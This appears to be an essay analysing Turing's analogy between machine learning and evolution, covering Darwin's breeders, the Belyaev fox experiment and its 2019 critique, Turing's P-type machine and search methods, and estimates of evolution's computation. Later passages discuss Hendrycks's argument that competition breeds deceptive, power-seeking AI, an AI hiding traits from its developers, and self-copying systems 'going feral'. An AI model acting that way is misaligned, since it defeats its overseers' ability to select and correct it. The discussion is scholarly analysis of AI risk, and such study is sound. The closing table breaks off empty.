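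Human contributions often made more difference than the choice of search method. ShinkaEvolve found the best known packing of circles in a square in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues got 0.3521 with every method they tried. When they rewrote the problem to search a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

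## Selection: natural selection, breeding and the experimenter's judgement

Turing's third identification equates natural selection with the experimenter's judgement, but natural selection involves no judgement. The resistant RNA in Lewontin's test tube was selected without anyone having to prefer it, whereas Turing's experimenter compares his machines and wants something from them.

Lewontin's three conditions still fit if interpreted loosely. The child machines vary, and a new one can inherit whatever the experimenter keeps from the old design. But a child machine does not reproduce itself; it has "offspring" only if the experimenter decides to build another like it, so its fitness depends entirely on his judgement.

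### Darwin's breeders

Animal breeders are in a similar position, and Charles Darwin discussed them early in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) to prepare his readers for natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich also move from breeding to natural selection in *The Selfish Machine?*. In "methodical" selection, a breeder has a trait in mind and breeds from the animals that show it. In "unconscious" selection, people favour certain animals, and the breed changes over generations without anyone planning it. Natural selection happens without anyone favouring particular animals.

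Methodical and unconscious selection are both forms of artificial selection. Both meet Lewontin's conditions, as natural selection does, because the conditions do not specify why some variants reproduce more than others. Turing's third identification, of natural selection with the experimenter's judgement, is therefore sound at that general level. More specifically, his procedure is methodical selection rather than natural selection.

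Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich point out that house cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Breeders can choose only among animals that survive and mate in captivity, so some natural selection continues on every farm. Child machines would be more thoroughly domesticated than any animal, because they do not have to survive or find a mate.

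Turing's experimenter can also design the mutations, which traditional breeders could not do. Boudry and Friederich distinguish the direction of variation from the direction of selection, and they consider selection more important. Even if every change is random, the person who selects determines which traits spread.

### What a judge can do, and where he can go wrong

A judge can reject a machine for a fault that does the machine no harm. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, so human dislike of aggression makes it a disadvantage for the dog. Darwin wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", while natural selection works for the good of the organism. Turing's experimenter could likewise abandon a machine that learns well if its answers are too long to read.

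The experimenter can also look ahead. Suppose a new child machine does worse in its first lessons because it has a more general kind of memory, which takes longer to fill. An experimenter who expects the memory to help in later lessons can keep the design, whereas natural selection cannot favour a variant for what its descendants might achieve. He can also raise his standard by setting harder lessons once every machine passes the easy ones. Natural environments change too, but not for the purpose of improving the animals in them.

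The experimenter wants an intelligent machine but can measure only how well it does in the lessons he gives it, so he may select one that does well in them without being intelligent. Natural selection does not carry this risk, because reproduction in nature is not a stand-in for a quality that somebody wanted.

Darwin noticed that breeders can act only on "external and visible characters", whereas natural selection can act on every internal organ. The experimenter is limited in a similar way, since he judges a machine mainly by its answers. A machine that has memorised the lesson book looks like one that has understood it until somebody asks a question that is not in the book. The experimenter can devise such a question, but only if he suspects memorisation.

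Even an accurate judge may choose a poor standard. Breeders selected pugs for flat faces, which also made it hard for the dogs to breathe. OpenAI made a similar mistake when it rewarded a "Nerdy" personality with a signal that also favoured mentions of goblins.

### The farm foxes

The best-known experiment in artificial selection began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness at an institute in Novosibirsk. He wanted to know whether selection for behaviour alone could produce the other traits that many domestic animals share, such as floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. His colleague Trut describes the first forty years in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

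Belyaev started with 30 male and 100 female foxes, most of them from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Every month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the researchers put the foxes into three classes. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes let people handle them but showed no friendliness, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. The researchers did not train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any increase in tameness would come from breeding.

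As the foxes became tamer, the team had to change its standard for judging them. In the sixth generation it added a class called the "domesticated elite" above Class I, for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. The elite made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation, 35% by the twentieth, and 70 to 80% of the population by the time Trut wrote.

Selection was strict enough to explain this speed. In later years, the team typically bred from no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. Trut reports that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. Animal breeders have a standard formula for the expected change per generation:

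change in offspring = heritability × lead of the chosen parents

Heritability is the share of the variation that parents pass on, and the lead is how far the chosen parents stand above the average. If tameness follows a bell curve, the top 5% of males average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the top 20% of females about 1.4. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely the scores spread.) The parents' average lead is then about 1.7, which gives

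0.35 × 1.7 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations per generation

This estimate is rough because it treats all the genetic variation as heritable in the simplest way and combines figures from different decades. Still, at anything near this rate, ten generations would be enough to change the foxes greatly without new mutations.

The foxes also changed physically. From the eighth to tenth generations, some had patches of missing pigment, and then some had floppy ears and rolled tails. Shorter legs and tails appeared after 15 to 20 generations. Most of these traits were rare, ranging from a few foxes per hundred to a few per ten thousand. Belyaev argued that selection for tameness alters genes that regulate hormones and brain chemistry, and that those genes influence many other parts of development.

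### The 2019 challenge

Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced the foxes' ancestry to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada. Farmers there had been breeding foxes since the 1880s for their coats and, to some extent, their behaviour. Leo Frank, a promoter of the fur trade, shipped 65 pairs to Russia in 1928, and a photograph from 1922 shows him with a calm fox in his arms. Trut had already written that the founding foxes were tamer than wild ones, but many later accounts described the experiment as starting with wild animals.

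Lord and colleagues set three tests for a trait that supposedly comes with tameness. It should appear, or quickly become more common, when selection for tameness begins. It should be significantly more frequent in the selected population. Within that population, tamer foxes should be more likely to have it. None of the traits reported in the foxes passed all three tests, in foxes or in any of the seven other species they examined, though the necessary data did not exist for many traits.

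| Trait | First recorded | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected farm foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches without pigment | Prince Edward Island | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | Unknown | 9% | 1% |
| Ears slow to stand up | Prince Edward Island | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The difference in ears is tiny. The differences in coats and tails are much larger, but Lord and colleagues argue that chance could explain them. Both populations descended from small groups of founders, and in a small population a gene can become common by luck. Trut had ruled out inbreeding as the explanation because the team kept it low by crossing its foxes with animals from other farms, but that answers only part of the objection. With only one tame population, researchers cannot tell whether its white patches came from selection or from luck. Breeding several populations separately for tameness would be a much better test.

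The dispute continued after 2019. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reported that Trut disputed the new argument. In a published reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, other researchers accepted some of the points about the foxes' origins but called the three tests too restrictive. The skull measurements in *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021) support the challengers. Wild foxes differed more from both groups of farm foxes than those groups differed from each other, which suggests that much of the change came before 1959, although the samples were small. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) proposes that the shared traits of domestic animals come from changes in how they reproduce.

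Belyaev's selected foxes inherit differences in social behaviour, the trait he selected for, and Lord and colleagues do not dispute this. Their argument is about the other traits. Turing's experimenter would face the same uncertainty. If he chooses machines that learn quickly and they also turn out to be talkative, the two traits may share a cause, or the talkativeness may have been in the original design. Unlike Belyaev, he can return to the first machine and repeat the whole series.

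### Breeding as a model for training

Turing's experimenter acts as a breeder in the outer loop. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed comparing breeding with the inner loop, where gradient descent trains one network. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had drawn pessimistic conclusions about AI partly from human evolution.

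Christiano considers natural selection a "relatively weak analogy" for training, mainly because people can shape training deliberately. Developers choose the examples a network learns from and the behaviour they reward. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and corrigible (willing to accept correction) would quite likely have both traits across the range of behaviour that humans now show. If the smartest of these friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he finds it plausible that it would fail only at a level far beyond present human abilities.

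This is a thought experiment, and Christiano calls the conclusion tentative. Dogs and foxes give it some support, because breeders did get friendlier animals. Several tame foxes escaped for days, and all of them came back. But these animals never became clever enough to do much harm if their friendliness failed, so they are weak evidence about a system more capable than its breeders.

Selection also controls only the traits that affect its results. Tigers are bright orange, which is a poor colour for hiding from humans, but their prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so selection did not remove the orange fur. A developer's tests may likewise overlook traits that could matter later, when people use the system in a new setting. Breeders face less of this danger because they start with a familiar animal, and even an unusual dog is much like other dogs. A network that starts from random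 weights has no such starting point, so its untested traits could vary much more widely.

One answer is that training gives developers far finer control than breeders have. Developers can correct a network on billions of examples, and nobody could breed a dog to speak English. Networks may also tend to learn simple solutions, which would rule out many of the strange ones. But the simplest solution that passes the tests may not be the one the developers want.

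Breeding is also a poor model of how a network comes to meet the standard set in training. A breeder picks among animals whose differences arose by chance, whereas gradient descent changes a single network in a direction that the training programme calculates. Breeding is still a good model of who sets the standard.

### Competition among developers

Turing imagined one experimenter, whereas AI now has many competing developers. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that this competition amounts to natural selection. As Boudry and Friederich report his argument, there are many AI systems, some do better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of the successful ones, so Lewontin's conditions hold. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, because animals that protect themselves and gather resources usually leave more offspring. Hendrycks expects that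 companies and governments trying to beat their rivals will adopt the most effective systems they can find and hand these systems more and more decisions. He expects the systems to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

Hendrycks thus applies evolution at a level above Turing's outer loop, to the competition between different developers' systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that such competition can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. His premise needs only the broad sense, which includes breeding, while his conclusion about selfishness depends on blind selection, which nobody directs. Breeding has no general tendency to produce selfish animals, because the result depends on what the breeders want.

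Boudry and Friederich think AI systems are still domesticated. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not emerge from varied copies that GPT-4 made of itself and that competed in the wild. They add that "domesticated" does not mean safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select the most lethal AI systems while keeping full control over which ones it copies.

They also deny that commercial competition must make a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI has many more uses than an aeroplane, and so many more ways to go wrong, and that its developers understand it much less well. But for most of history,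 breeders controlled selection without knowing anything about DNA.

This is a good reply to the claim that competition by itself breeds selfishness, but a less convincing reason to expect safe products. Plane crashes are widely reported, whereas the buyer of an AI system may not notice a fault that appears rarely or late. A market is also closer to Darwin's unconscious selection than to the methodical kind, since the overall result comes from many customers' separate choices and nobody chooses it. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition can have unintended effects.

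An intelligent system might also work out what its developers are selecting for and hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish system could do this, but they object that the argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Selection could build up selfishness gradually only if the deception continued over many generations of systems without the developers noticing and responding. They see no compelling reason to expect that. A single deceptive system could still cause a catastrophe, but not as a result of natural selection.

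They do agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without human control, and the copies varied and competed for computing time and money, the systems would have "gone feral" and blind selection could take over. But it might not, because systems intelligent enough to plan might direct their own evolution.

### Leiber's puzzle

In *Turing and the Fragility and Insubstantiality of Evolutionary Explanations* (2001), the philosopher Justin Leiber found a tension between Turing's use of evolution in 1950 as a model for building a mind and his later work on biology. In *The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis* (1952), Turing asked how a nearly uniform embryo can develop a pattern. He showed mathematically that two chemicals can produce one if they react with each other and spread through the tissue at different rates. This explanation relies on physics and chemistry,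 not natural selection. Leiber places Turing in the tradition of the biologist D'Arcy Thompson, who saw evolutionary explanations as a kind of history, perhaps useful for suggesting ideas but not part of biology as a natural science.

Part of the answer is that Turing's 1952 paper was meant to explain how an organism gets its form, while his 1950 paper recommended a way to build machines. Talk of purposes is suspect in an account of embryos, but an experimenter does have purposes. Turing could therefore model his method on evolution without relying on evolution to explain any living thing.

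Some tension remains. Turing called the survival of the fittest "a slow method for measuring advantages", which treats natural selection as a poor way of doing the experimenter's job, and his hope of beating evolution depends on that description.

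## Search: Turing's second comparison, between learning and evolution

In the three identifications, Turing compared evolution to an experimenter's trials of one child machine after another. Near the end of the 1950 paper, in a paragraph about random numbers, he also compared it to learning within a single machine. This second comparison takes up an idea from his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, where he had treated problem-solving as a kind of search.

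### Three kinds of search

Turing assumed in 1948 that any problem requiring initiative could be turned into a search for a whole number with some required property. For example, writing a programme for a certain task amounts to finding the right number, because a computer stores a programme as a row of 0s and 1s, which can also be read as a whole number in binary.

Testing 1, 2, 3 and so on would eventually reach the right number, but Turing estimated that it would normally lie between 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Written in binary, these numbers are programmes about a thousand to a million digits long. At a billion tests a second, a machine would need more than 10²⁸⁴ years to reach the bottom of that range. Turing could write a thousand digits of programme in a day, so he was clearly not working through the numbers in order.

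Turing distinguished three kinds of search. In *Turing and the Integration of Human and Machine Intelligence*, Sterrett tells them apart by who or what does the searching.

| Search | Who or what searches | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual | A brain | Combinations with particular properties |
| Genetical or evolutionary | Nature | A combination of genes with survival value |
| Cultural | The human community | New techniques |

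The third kind reflects Turing's view, also present in his story of the talking wolves, that an isolated person develops no intellectual power. People spend their first twenty years or so absorbing other people's techniques and may then add a few discoveries. He therefore credited the search for new techniques to the whole community.

Turing thought the "remarkable success" of the evolutionary search confirmed to some extent that intellectual activity consists mainly of search. This is a weak argument. Evolution is evidence that a search among combinations can produce something as intricate as a brain, but the brain itself might not work by searching.

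Sterrett takes the genetical search literally. She thinks Turing believed in 1948 that natural selection really does search for combinations of genes, whereas she reads the three identifications of 1950 as only an analogy. She supports this with the timing of his 1948 draft, which he finished some time after 8 July. An international genetics congress met that month, and its president, Muller, described genes there as combinations of chemical components. The timing is weak evidence, but Turing's wording supports her reading, because he listed evolution as one search beside two others.

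Turing then worked at the National Physical Laboratory. Its director, Sir Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, dismissed the report as a "schoolboy essay", as Taylor and colleagues recount. *Evolutionary Turing in the Context of Evolutionary Machines* (Burgin and Eberbach, 2013) reports that he thought it unsuitable for publication. It was not published until 1968, fourteen years after Turing's death, and by then others had developed neural networks without it. *On Alan Turing's Anticipation of Connectionism* (Copeland and Proudfoot, 1996) reports that Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early network called the perceptron, seems not to have heard of Turing's machines.

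### The P-type machine

One learning machine in the 1948 report, the P-type, was simple enough for Turing to run by hand on paper. Copeland and Proudfoot identify it as the child machine of the experiments he mentioned in 1950. It is a modified Turing machine (the simple abstract computer he described in 1936) with no tape and with two extra inputs, "pleasure" and "pain". Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, points out that these names imply no feelings, and that a pain signal could equally be called a "cancellation instruction".

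At any moment the machine is in one of a fixed number of states. Each state has an action and a control symbol, 0 or 1, which determines the next state. Before training, many of the symbols are missing. Copeland and Proudfoot give a simplified example with five states and two possible actions, A and B.

| State | Control symbol | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing | A | 2 if the symbol is 0, 3 if it is 1 |
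| 2 | 0, definite | B | 4 |
| 3 | 1, tentative | B | 2 |
| 4 | Missing | A | 3 if the symbol is 0, 4 if it is 1 |
| 5 | 1, definite | B | 1 |

The last column follows from Turing's rule: double the number of the present state, add 1 if the control symbol is 1, divide by the number of states, and take the remainder. The machine then works as follows:

1. It performs the action for its present state and looks up the control symbol.
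2. If the symbol is missing, it picks 0 or 1 at random and enters it as tentative.
3. It moves to the next state and starts again.
4. If the teacher sends a pleasure signal, every tentative symbol becomes definite.
5. If the teacher sends a pain signal, the machine erases every tentative symbol.

Suppose the machine starts in state 2, and the teacher does not want it to do A twice in a row. It does B, moves to state 4 and does A. State 4 has no symbol, so the machine draws one. If it draws 1, it stays in state 4 and does A again, and the teacher sends a pain signal. The machine erases the 1 and draws again, with an even chance of making the same mistake. When it draws 0, it moves to state 3 and does B, and the teacher can send a pleasure signal to make the 0 permanent.

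These signals affect every tentative symbol, whether or not it contributed to the result. The pain also erases the tentative symbol in state 3, which had nothing to do with the mistake. Pleasure makes all the tentative symbols permanent, and later pain cannot remove them. By 1950 Turing seems to have wanted learning to be less permanent, because he wrote that learned processes could not be unlearned if their results were completely certain.

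The P-type has some of the ingredients of evolution. Random draws supply the variation, the teacher selects through signals, and the definite symbols preserve what the teacher approved. But there is only one machine and it has no offspring, so Lewontin's conditions of differential reproduction and inheritance do not apply. The variation also differs, because the machine tries a 1 and later a 0, whereas in nature individuals with both variants can live at the same time.

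Burgin and Eberbach nevertheless credit the 1948 report with proposing a genetic algorithm. They are referring to another of Turing's designs, the B-type, a random network in which an outside agent can switch connections on and off. They say the network was to learn its switch settings by "a kind of genetic algorithm". Copeland and Proudfoot found that Turing had no algorithm for training B-types and that he considered the search for one a central problem. Calling evolution a search is also not the same as proposing to run it on a computer, with a population of candidates to select from.

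### What the P-type could learn

Turing's greatest success was to turn a P-type into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given the right instructions and enough memory. He had to give it a tape as external memory, because training the plain version to do this was "not easy". He found the result interesting but called his training method "perhaps a little disappointing". According to Copeland and Proudfoot, the method demanded considerable intelligence from the trainer, and Turing thought it too unlike the way a child learns. It also wasn't the kind of general teaching procedure he had been looking for.

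A small calculation may explain why the trainer had to work so hard. Suppose a machine has 20 missing symbols, each with two possible values, and only one combination works. If the teacher can judge only the finished table, each random attempt has one chance in 2²⁰ of being right, so the machine needs about a million attempts on average. If the teacher can signal after every symbol, each symbol takes two draws on average and the whole table takes 40. But to do this the teacher must know what each symbol contributes to the finished behaviour, which is nearly enough knowledge to write the programme himself.

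Rouly's *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines* describes later tests on a computer. He put simulated mice in a box with four feeding stations, only one of which worked at a time. The mice could smell food, and a fall in hunger counted as pleasure. A first group of 255 mice could not learn, and they failed to survive. Another 255 had P-type controllers, which chose from a library of ready-made behaviours. Most of these failed too, and several did slightly better, but three adapted so well that Rouly had to end their runs for lack of time. These three each made about 20,000 movements, compared with an average of 2,870 for the whole group, and had learned to stay near the food instead of exploring.

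Rouly considers the three successes far beyond chance. The comparison with the first group partly supports him, since no mouse survived without learning. But all 255 learners had the same kind of controller, so lucky early draws probably explain much of the huge gap between the best three and the rest. Rouly concludes that the P-type seems little more than a "hill-climber", a method that moves step by step towards whatever improves its situation.

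He also sometimes gave a new mouse the table that an earlier one had learned. The new mice seemed to survive better if their predecessors had done well, although he made only informal comparisons. This adds the inheritance that Turing's machine lacked, though the inheritance is Lamarckian.

### Random and systematic search

Turing returned to search in 1950, when he explained why a learning machine should probably include a random element. He imagined looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can start at 51 and count upwards, or draw numbers at random until one works. Random drawing needs no record of the numbers already tried. It may try the same number twice, but Turing thought this hardly mattered if there were several solutions. Counting upwards may require first searching "an enormous block without any solutions".

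In his own example, counting works better than drawing at random. The only solution is 81, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81, and counting from 51 reaches it on the 31st try. Random draws from the 149 candidates, with repeats allowed, take 149 tries on average and have a 19% chance of finding 81 within the first 31. Thinking about the problem first would be faster than either method, because the answer has to be a perfect square, which leaves seven candidates, and 81 is the second. Sterrett thinks Turing meant this kind of reformulation by intellectual search.

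Random drawing does better than counting from the beginning when there are many solutions and they come late in the order. If ten of 1,000 candidates are solutions and all ten are in the last hundred, counting from the beginning takes at least 901 tries. A random draw has a one in 100 chance of success wherever the solutions lie, so random drawing takes 100 tries on average. The table gives the number of tries for this case and two others, with averages for all the random methods.

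| Candidates and solutions | Counting | Random, with repeats | Random, without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 candidates, one solution at 81 | 31 | 149 | 75 |
| 1,000 candidates, ten solutions in the last hundred | At least 901 | 100 | 91 |
| 1,000 candidates, ten solutions scattered by chance | 91 on average | 100 | 91 |

Turing was right that repeats matter little when there are several solutions. Allowing them doubles the work when there is one solution but adds only about a tenth when there are ten. The last row shows that random drawing is no better than counting when the solutions are scattered by chance, but it does protect the searcher from an unlucky arrangement.

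Turing then applied the example to learning, describing it as a search for behaviour that will satisfy "the teacher (or some other criterion)". He preferred the random method because he expected a very large number of satisfactory solutions, and he noted that "the analogous process of evolution" uses it too. Evolution could not use the systematic method, because there is no way to keep track of the combinations of genes already tried. The same harmful mutation can therefore appear repeatedly, just as a P-type machine can redraw a symbol that pain has erased.

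Random drawing is practical only if satisfactory solutions make up a large enough proportion of the possibilities, however many solutions there are. If 2⁹⁰⁰ of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible programmes were satisfactory, the solutions would far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, yet a random draw would find one only about once in 10³⁰ tries. Evolution can cope with odds like these because natural selection keeps partial successes and builds on them. Turing's published number puzzle leaves this out, since trying 80 gives no information about 81. The P-type machine he had built on paper in 1948 was a better model of evolution, because it keeps the symbols a teacher approves while its table is still incomplete and builds on them.

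### Many ways to satisfy the teacher

Turing gave no argument for his premise that many different solutions would satisfy the teacher. The five-state machine at least makes it plausible. Three of its symbols are missing or tentative, so there are eight ways to complete the table. The teacher who always starts the machine in state 2 and objects to two A's in a row would accept the four tables that have a 0 in state 4.

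Of these four machines, those with a 1 in state 3 repeat the sequence B, A, B, so they often do B twice in a row, while those with a 0 there alternate between B and A. The teacher never asked for either pattern, and a stricter teacher who also disliked repeated Bs would reject half of the machines that passed.

Even a stricter teacher would miss some differences. The two machines with a 1 in state 3 differ only in the symbol for state 1, which neither ever reaches from state 2, so they behave identically throughout the lessons. If somebody later starts them in state 5, one does B, A, B, A and the other does B, A, B, B.

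The lessons therefore narrow down the possible machines but do not determine which one the teacher gets. Turing mentioned the abundance of solutions only as a reason to search at random and did not discuss how the solutions might differ outside the classroom. Any of them will do for a builder who wants good answers to the teacher's questions, but the later argument from human evolution to unintended goals in AI depends on these differences.

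Turing's words "or some other criterion" also bring his second comparison closer to present-day training, because they allow a criterion other than a person's judgement of each answer. The criterion was hunger in Rouly's simulation, and it is a loss in a neural network. Turing had already suggested such an arrangement in 1948, in a passage that Copeland and Proudfoot quote. He proposed programming a learning machine into an electronic computer together with definite "teaching policies", leaving it alone for a good while, and then checking its progress like an "inspector of schools". Developers work in much the same way when they leave a training run going and test the network at intervals.

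This second comparison is therefore a closer precursor to the modern comparison between training and natural selection than the three identifications are. Here, a single system starts out largely random and changes until it meets a standard, so evolution corresponds to the inner loop. Turing gave the idea only a few sentences, and nothing in them suggests that he noticed he had moved evolution from one loop to the other.

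Turing did not anticipate how neural networks change during training. Copeland and Proudfoot think the key to successful training was adjustable weights, or something equivalent, which a programme can raise or lower by small amounts. Farley and Clark, two researchers at MIT, simulated a small network with such weights in 1954, the year Turing died. In a B-type, by contrast, each change flips a switch completely, which Copeland and Proudfoot call a "savage all-or-nothing shift". The same is true of the P-type's control symbols. Because a symbol can only be 0 or 1, a training programme cannot calculate a slope for it. The machine has to try a change to find out whether it helps, as in evolution.

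## Speed: whether an experimenter works faster than evolution

Turing hoped that his process would be "more expeditious than evolution", but he did not say how to measure its speed. A faster process could mean one that takes less calendar time, fewer trials or less computation, and a process can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A large bank of computers might test a trillion random designs in a year, which would take little calendar time but a great many trials and a lot of computation.

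### Calendar time and trials

The experimenter is working much faster than evolution did, measured in years. Animals have had neurons for roughly 600 million years, about eight million times as long as the 76 years since Turing proposed the child machine. If engineers needed another thousand years to match every ability of a human adult, they would still be more than 500,000 times faster than evolution. Belyaev's fox-breeding experiment also suggests that deliberate selection can change behaviour within a few generations.

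Some of this advantage has nothing to do with the experimenter's intelligence. Turing noted that the parts of a computer comparable to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster. Someone can also copy a programme without waiting for it to mature. Random mutation and blind selection would benefit from both if they ran on a computer. Developers can also trade one measure for another. According to the research institute Epoch AI, longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in the scale of training since 2018.

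Trials are harder to count. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. The lower figure must be too low, because the paper also reports 4 to 6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells alive today. For machines, Epoch AI lists more than 3,200 machine-learning systems since 1950, and Laufer and colleagues studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Neither count includes the many unpublished failures. Even so, if each of those Hugging Face models were a separate trial, there would be more than 10²³ organisms for each one.

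The two kinds of trial are very different, however, because one of Turing's trials includes a whole education and a judgement of the result, while a bacterium's life tests almost nothing relevant to intelligence. It is fairer to compare the amount of computation each process requires, and most of the later debate does this.

### Evolution as evidence that engineers can succeed

Turing used evolution as a model for a method. Later writers used it as evidence that the method, or some other, would work. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that evolved intelligence should give engineers confidence, just as birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put the argument in two premises, which Shulman and Bostrom quote. In short:

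1. Evolution produced human intelligence by a mechanical process, without miracles.
2. If evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

The conclusion is that people probably can. Few scientists would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. Shulman and Bostrom examine two ways of supporting it. One is that if a blind process produced intelligence, the problem cannot be extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it. The other is that engineers could simulate evolution on fast enough computers. Bostrom discusses much of the same material in *Superintelligence* (2014).

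The first route assumes that engineers can solve problems that were manageable for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evidence for this assumption has to come from outside the argument. The argument therefore cannot confirm Turing's hope of working faster than evolution, because it already assumes a milder version of that hope.

### The observation-selection objection

Both routes also assume that intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Its existence on Earth does not prove this, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. People would observe the same thing whether it evolved on almost every planet with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

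Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. In an example from Shulman and Bostrom, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Everyone is in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred after tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. There are 100 times as many people after tails, so the two effects cancel and the odds stay even.

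The Self-Indication Assumption, applied to planets, overwhelmingly favours easy evolution, because easy evolution would produce far more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence. The same assumption would also make us certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, if we gave that idea any nonzero probability.

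Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, we can't infer from our own existence how hard intelligence was to evolve, but we can learn something from other facts about evolution. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use separately from us, and crows and elephants also became clever in separate lineages. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but not necessarily in others, so these other cases are evidence that the step from a simple nervous system to a fairly capable brain is probably not very hard, at least on a planet like ours. The evidence does not cover the origin of nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say happened only once, or the last step to human-level intelligence.

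The timing of human evolution is also informative. Call a step "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Suppose Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and has 1.1 billion left. If intelligence required seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that got there as early as Earth would be

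(4.4 ÷ 5.5)⁷ ≈ 0.21

With a hundred hard steps, the share falls to about 2 in 10 billion. So Earth's history is strong evidence against a long series of lucky accidents, but one or two steps could still have been extremely unlikely. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the objection weakens the argument without defeating it, which seems right.

### How much computation evolution used

Researchers usually count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. To estimate evolution's total, Shulman and Bostrom started with 10¹⁹ insects and assumed that each had 10⁵ neurons, about as many as a fruit fly. They multiplied by ten to account for other animals, which gave 10²⁵ neurons alive at a time.

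The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second and an electrically realistic one about 1.2 million. The most detailed models cost at least a thousand times more than that, while models that treat groups of neurons together cost 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple one. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that a computer would need 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to get through a billion years of evolution in one year. Their lower figure seems to be a slip, because the cheapest neurons they describe give

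10²⁵ neurons × 1 operation per second × 10⁹ ≈ 10³⁴ operations per second

These rates are for a one-year run, which is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds. The published range is therefore 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations in total, or at least 3 × 10⁴¹ with the correction.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used worms instead in her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation. She assumed that our average ancestor did about as much computation as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

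10²¹ animals × 10⁴ operations per second × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ operations

Cotra estimates that the animals together perform 10²⁵ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons give the same rate under their lowest assumption about computation per neuron, so the two estimates nearly agree once the error is corrected. Most of the remaining spread comes from how closely one thinks a simulation must copy a neuron.

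Sempere objects that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the world that neurons respond to. He estimates that the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. Running it for Cotra's 10¹⁶ seconds would add 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which is negligible beside 10⁴¹. But one Minecraft world could hardly support 10²¹ worms, and a detailed copy of Earth could take more computation than all the brains in it. Shulman and Bostrom think a copy is unnecessary, since an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than nature.

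In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt (2023) collected the criticisms of Cotra's figure and proposed an alternative based on energy. They converted the energy that Earth has received from the Sun into a number of operations, assuming the efficiency of a human body. They regard the result as an upper limit because they expect most organisms to compute less efficiently than humans do. Ege Erdil had used the lowest energy per operation that physics allows, which gives a much higher limit.

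For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The last column divides each total by this figure. Such estimates are often indirect, and Epoch labels some of them "Speculative", including the one for Claude Opus 4.

| Estimate | Total operations | Multiple of the largest known run |
|---|---|---|
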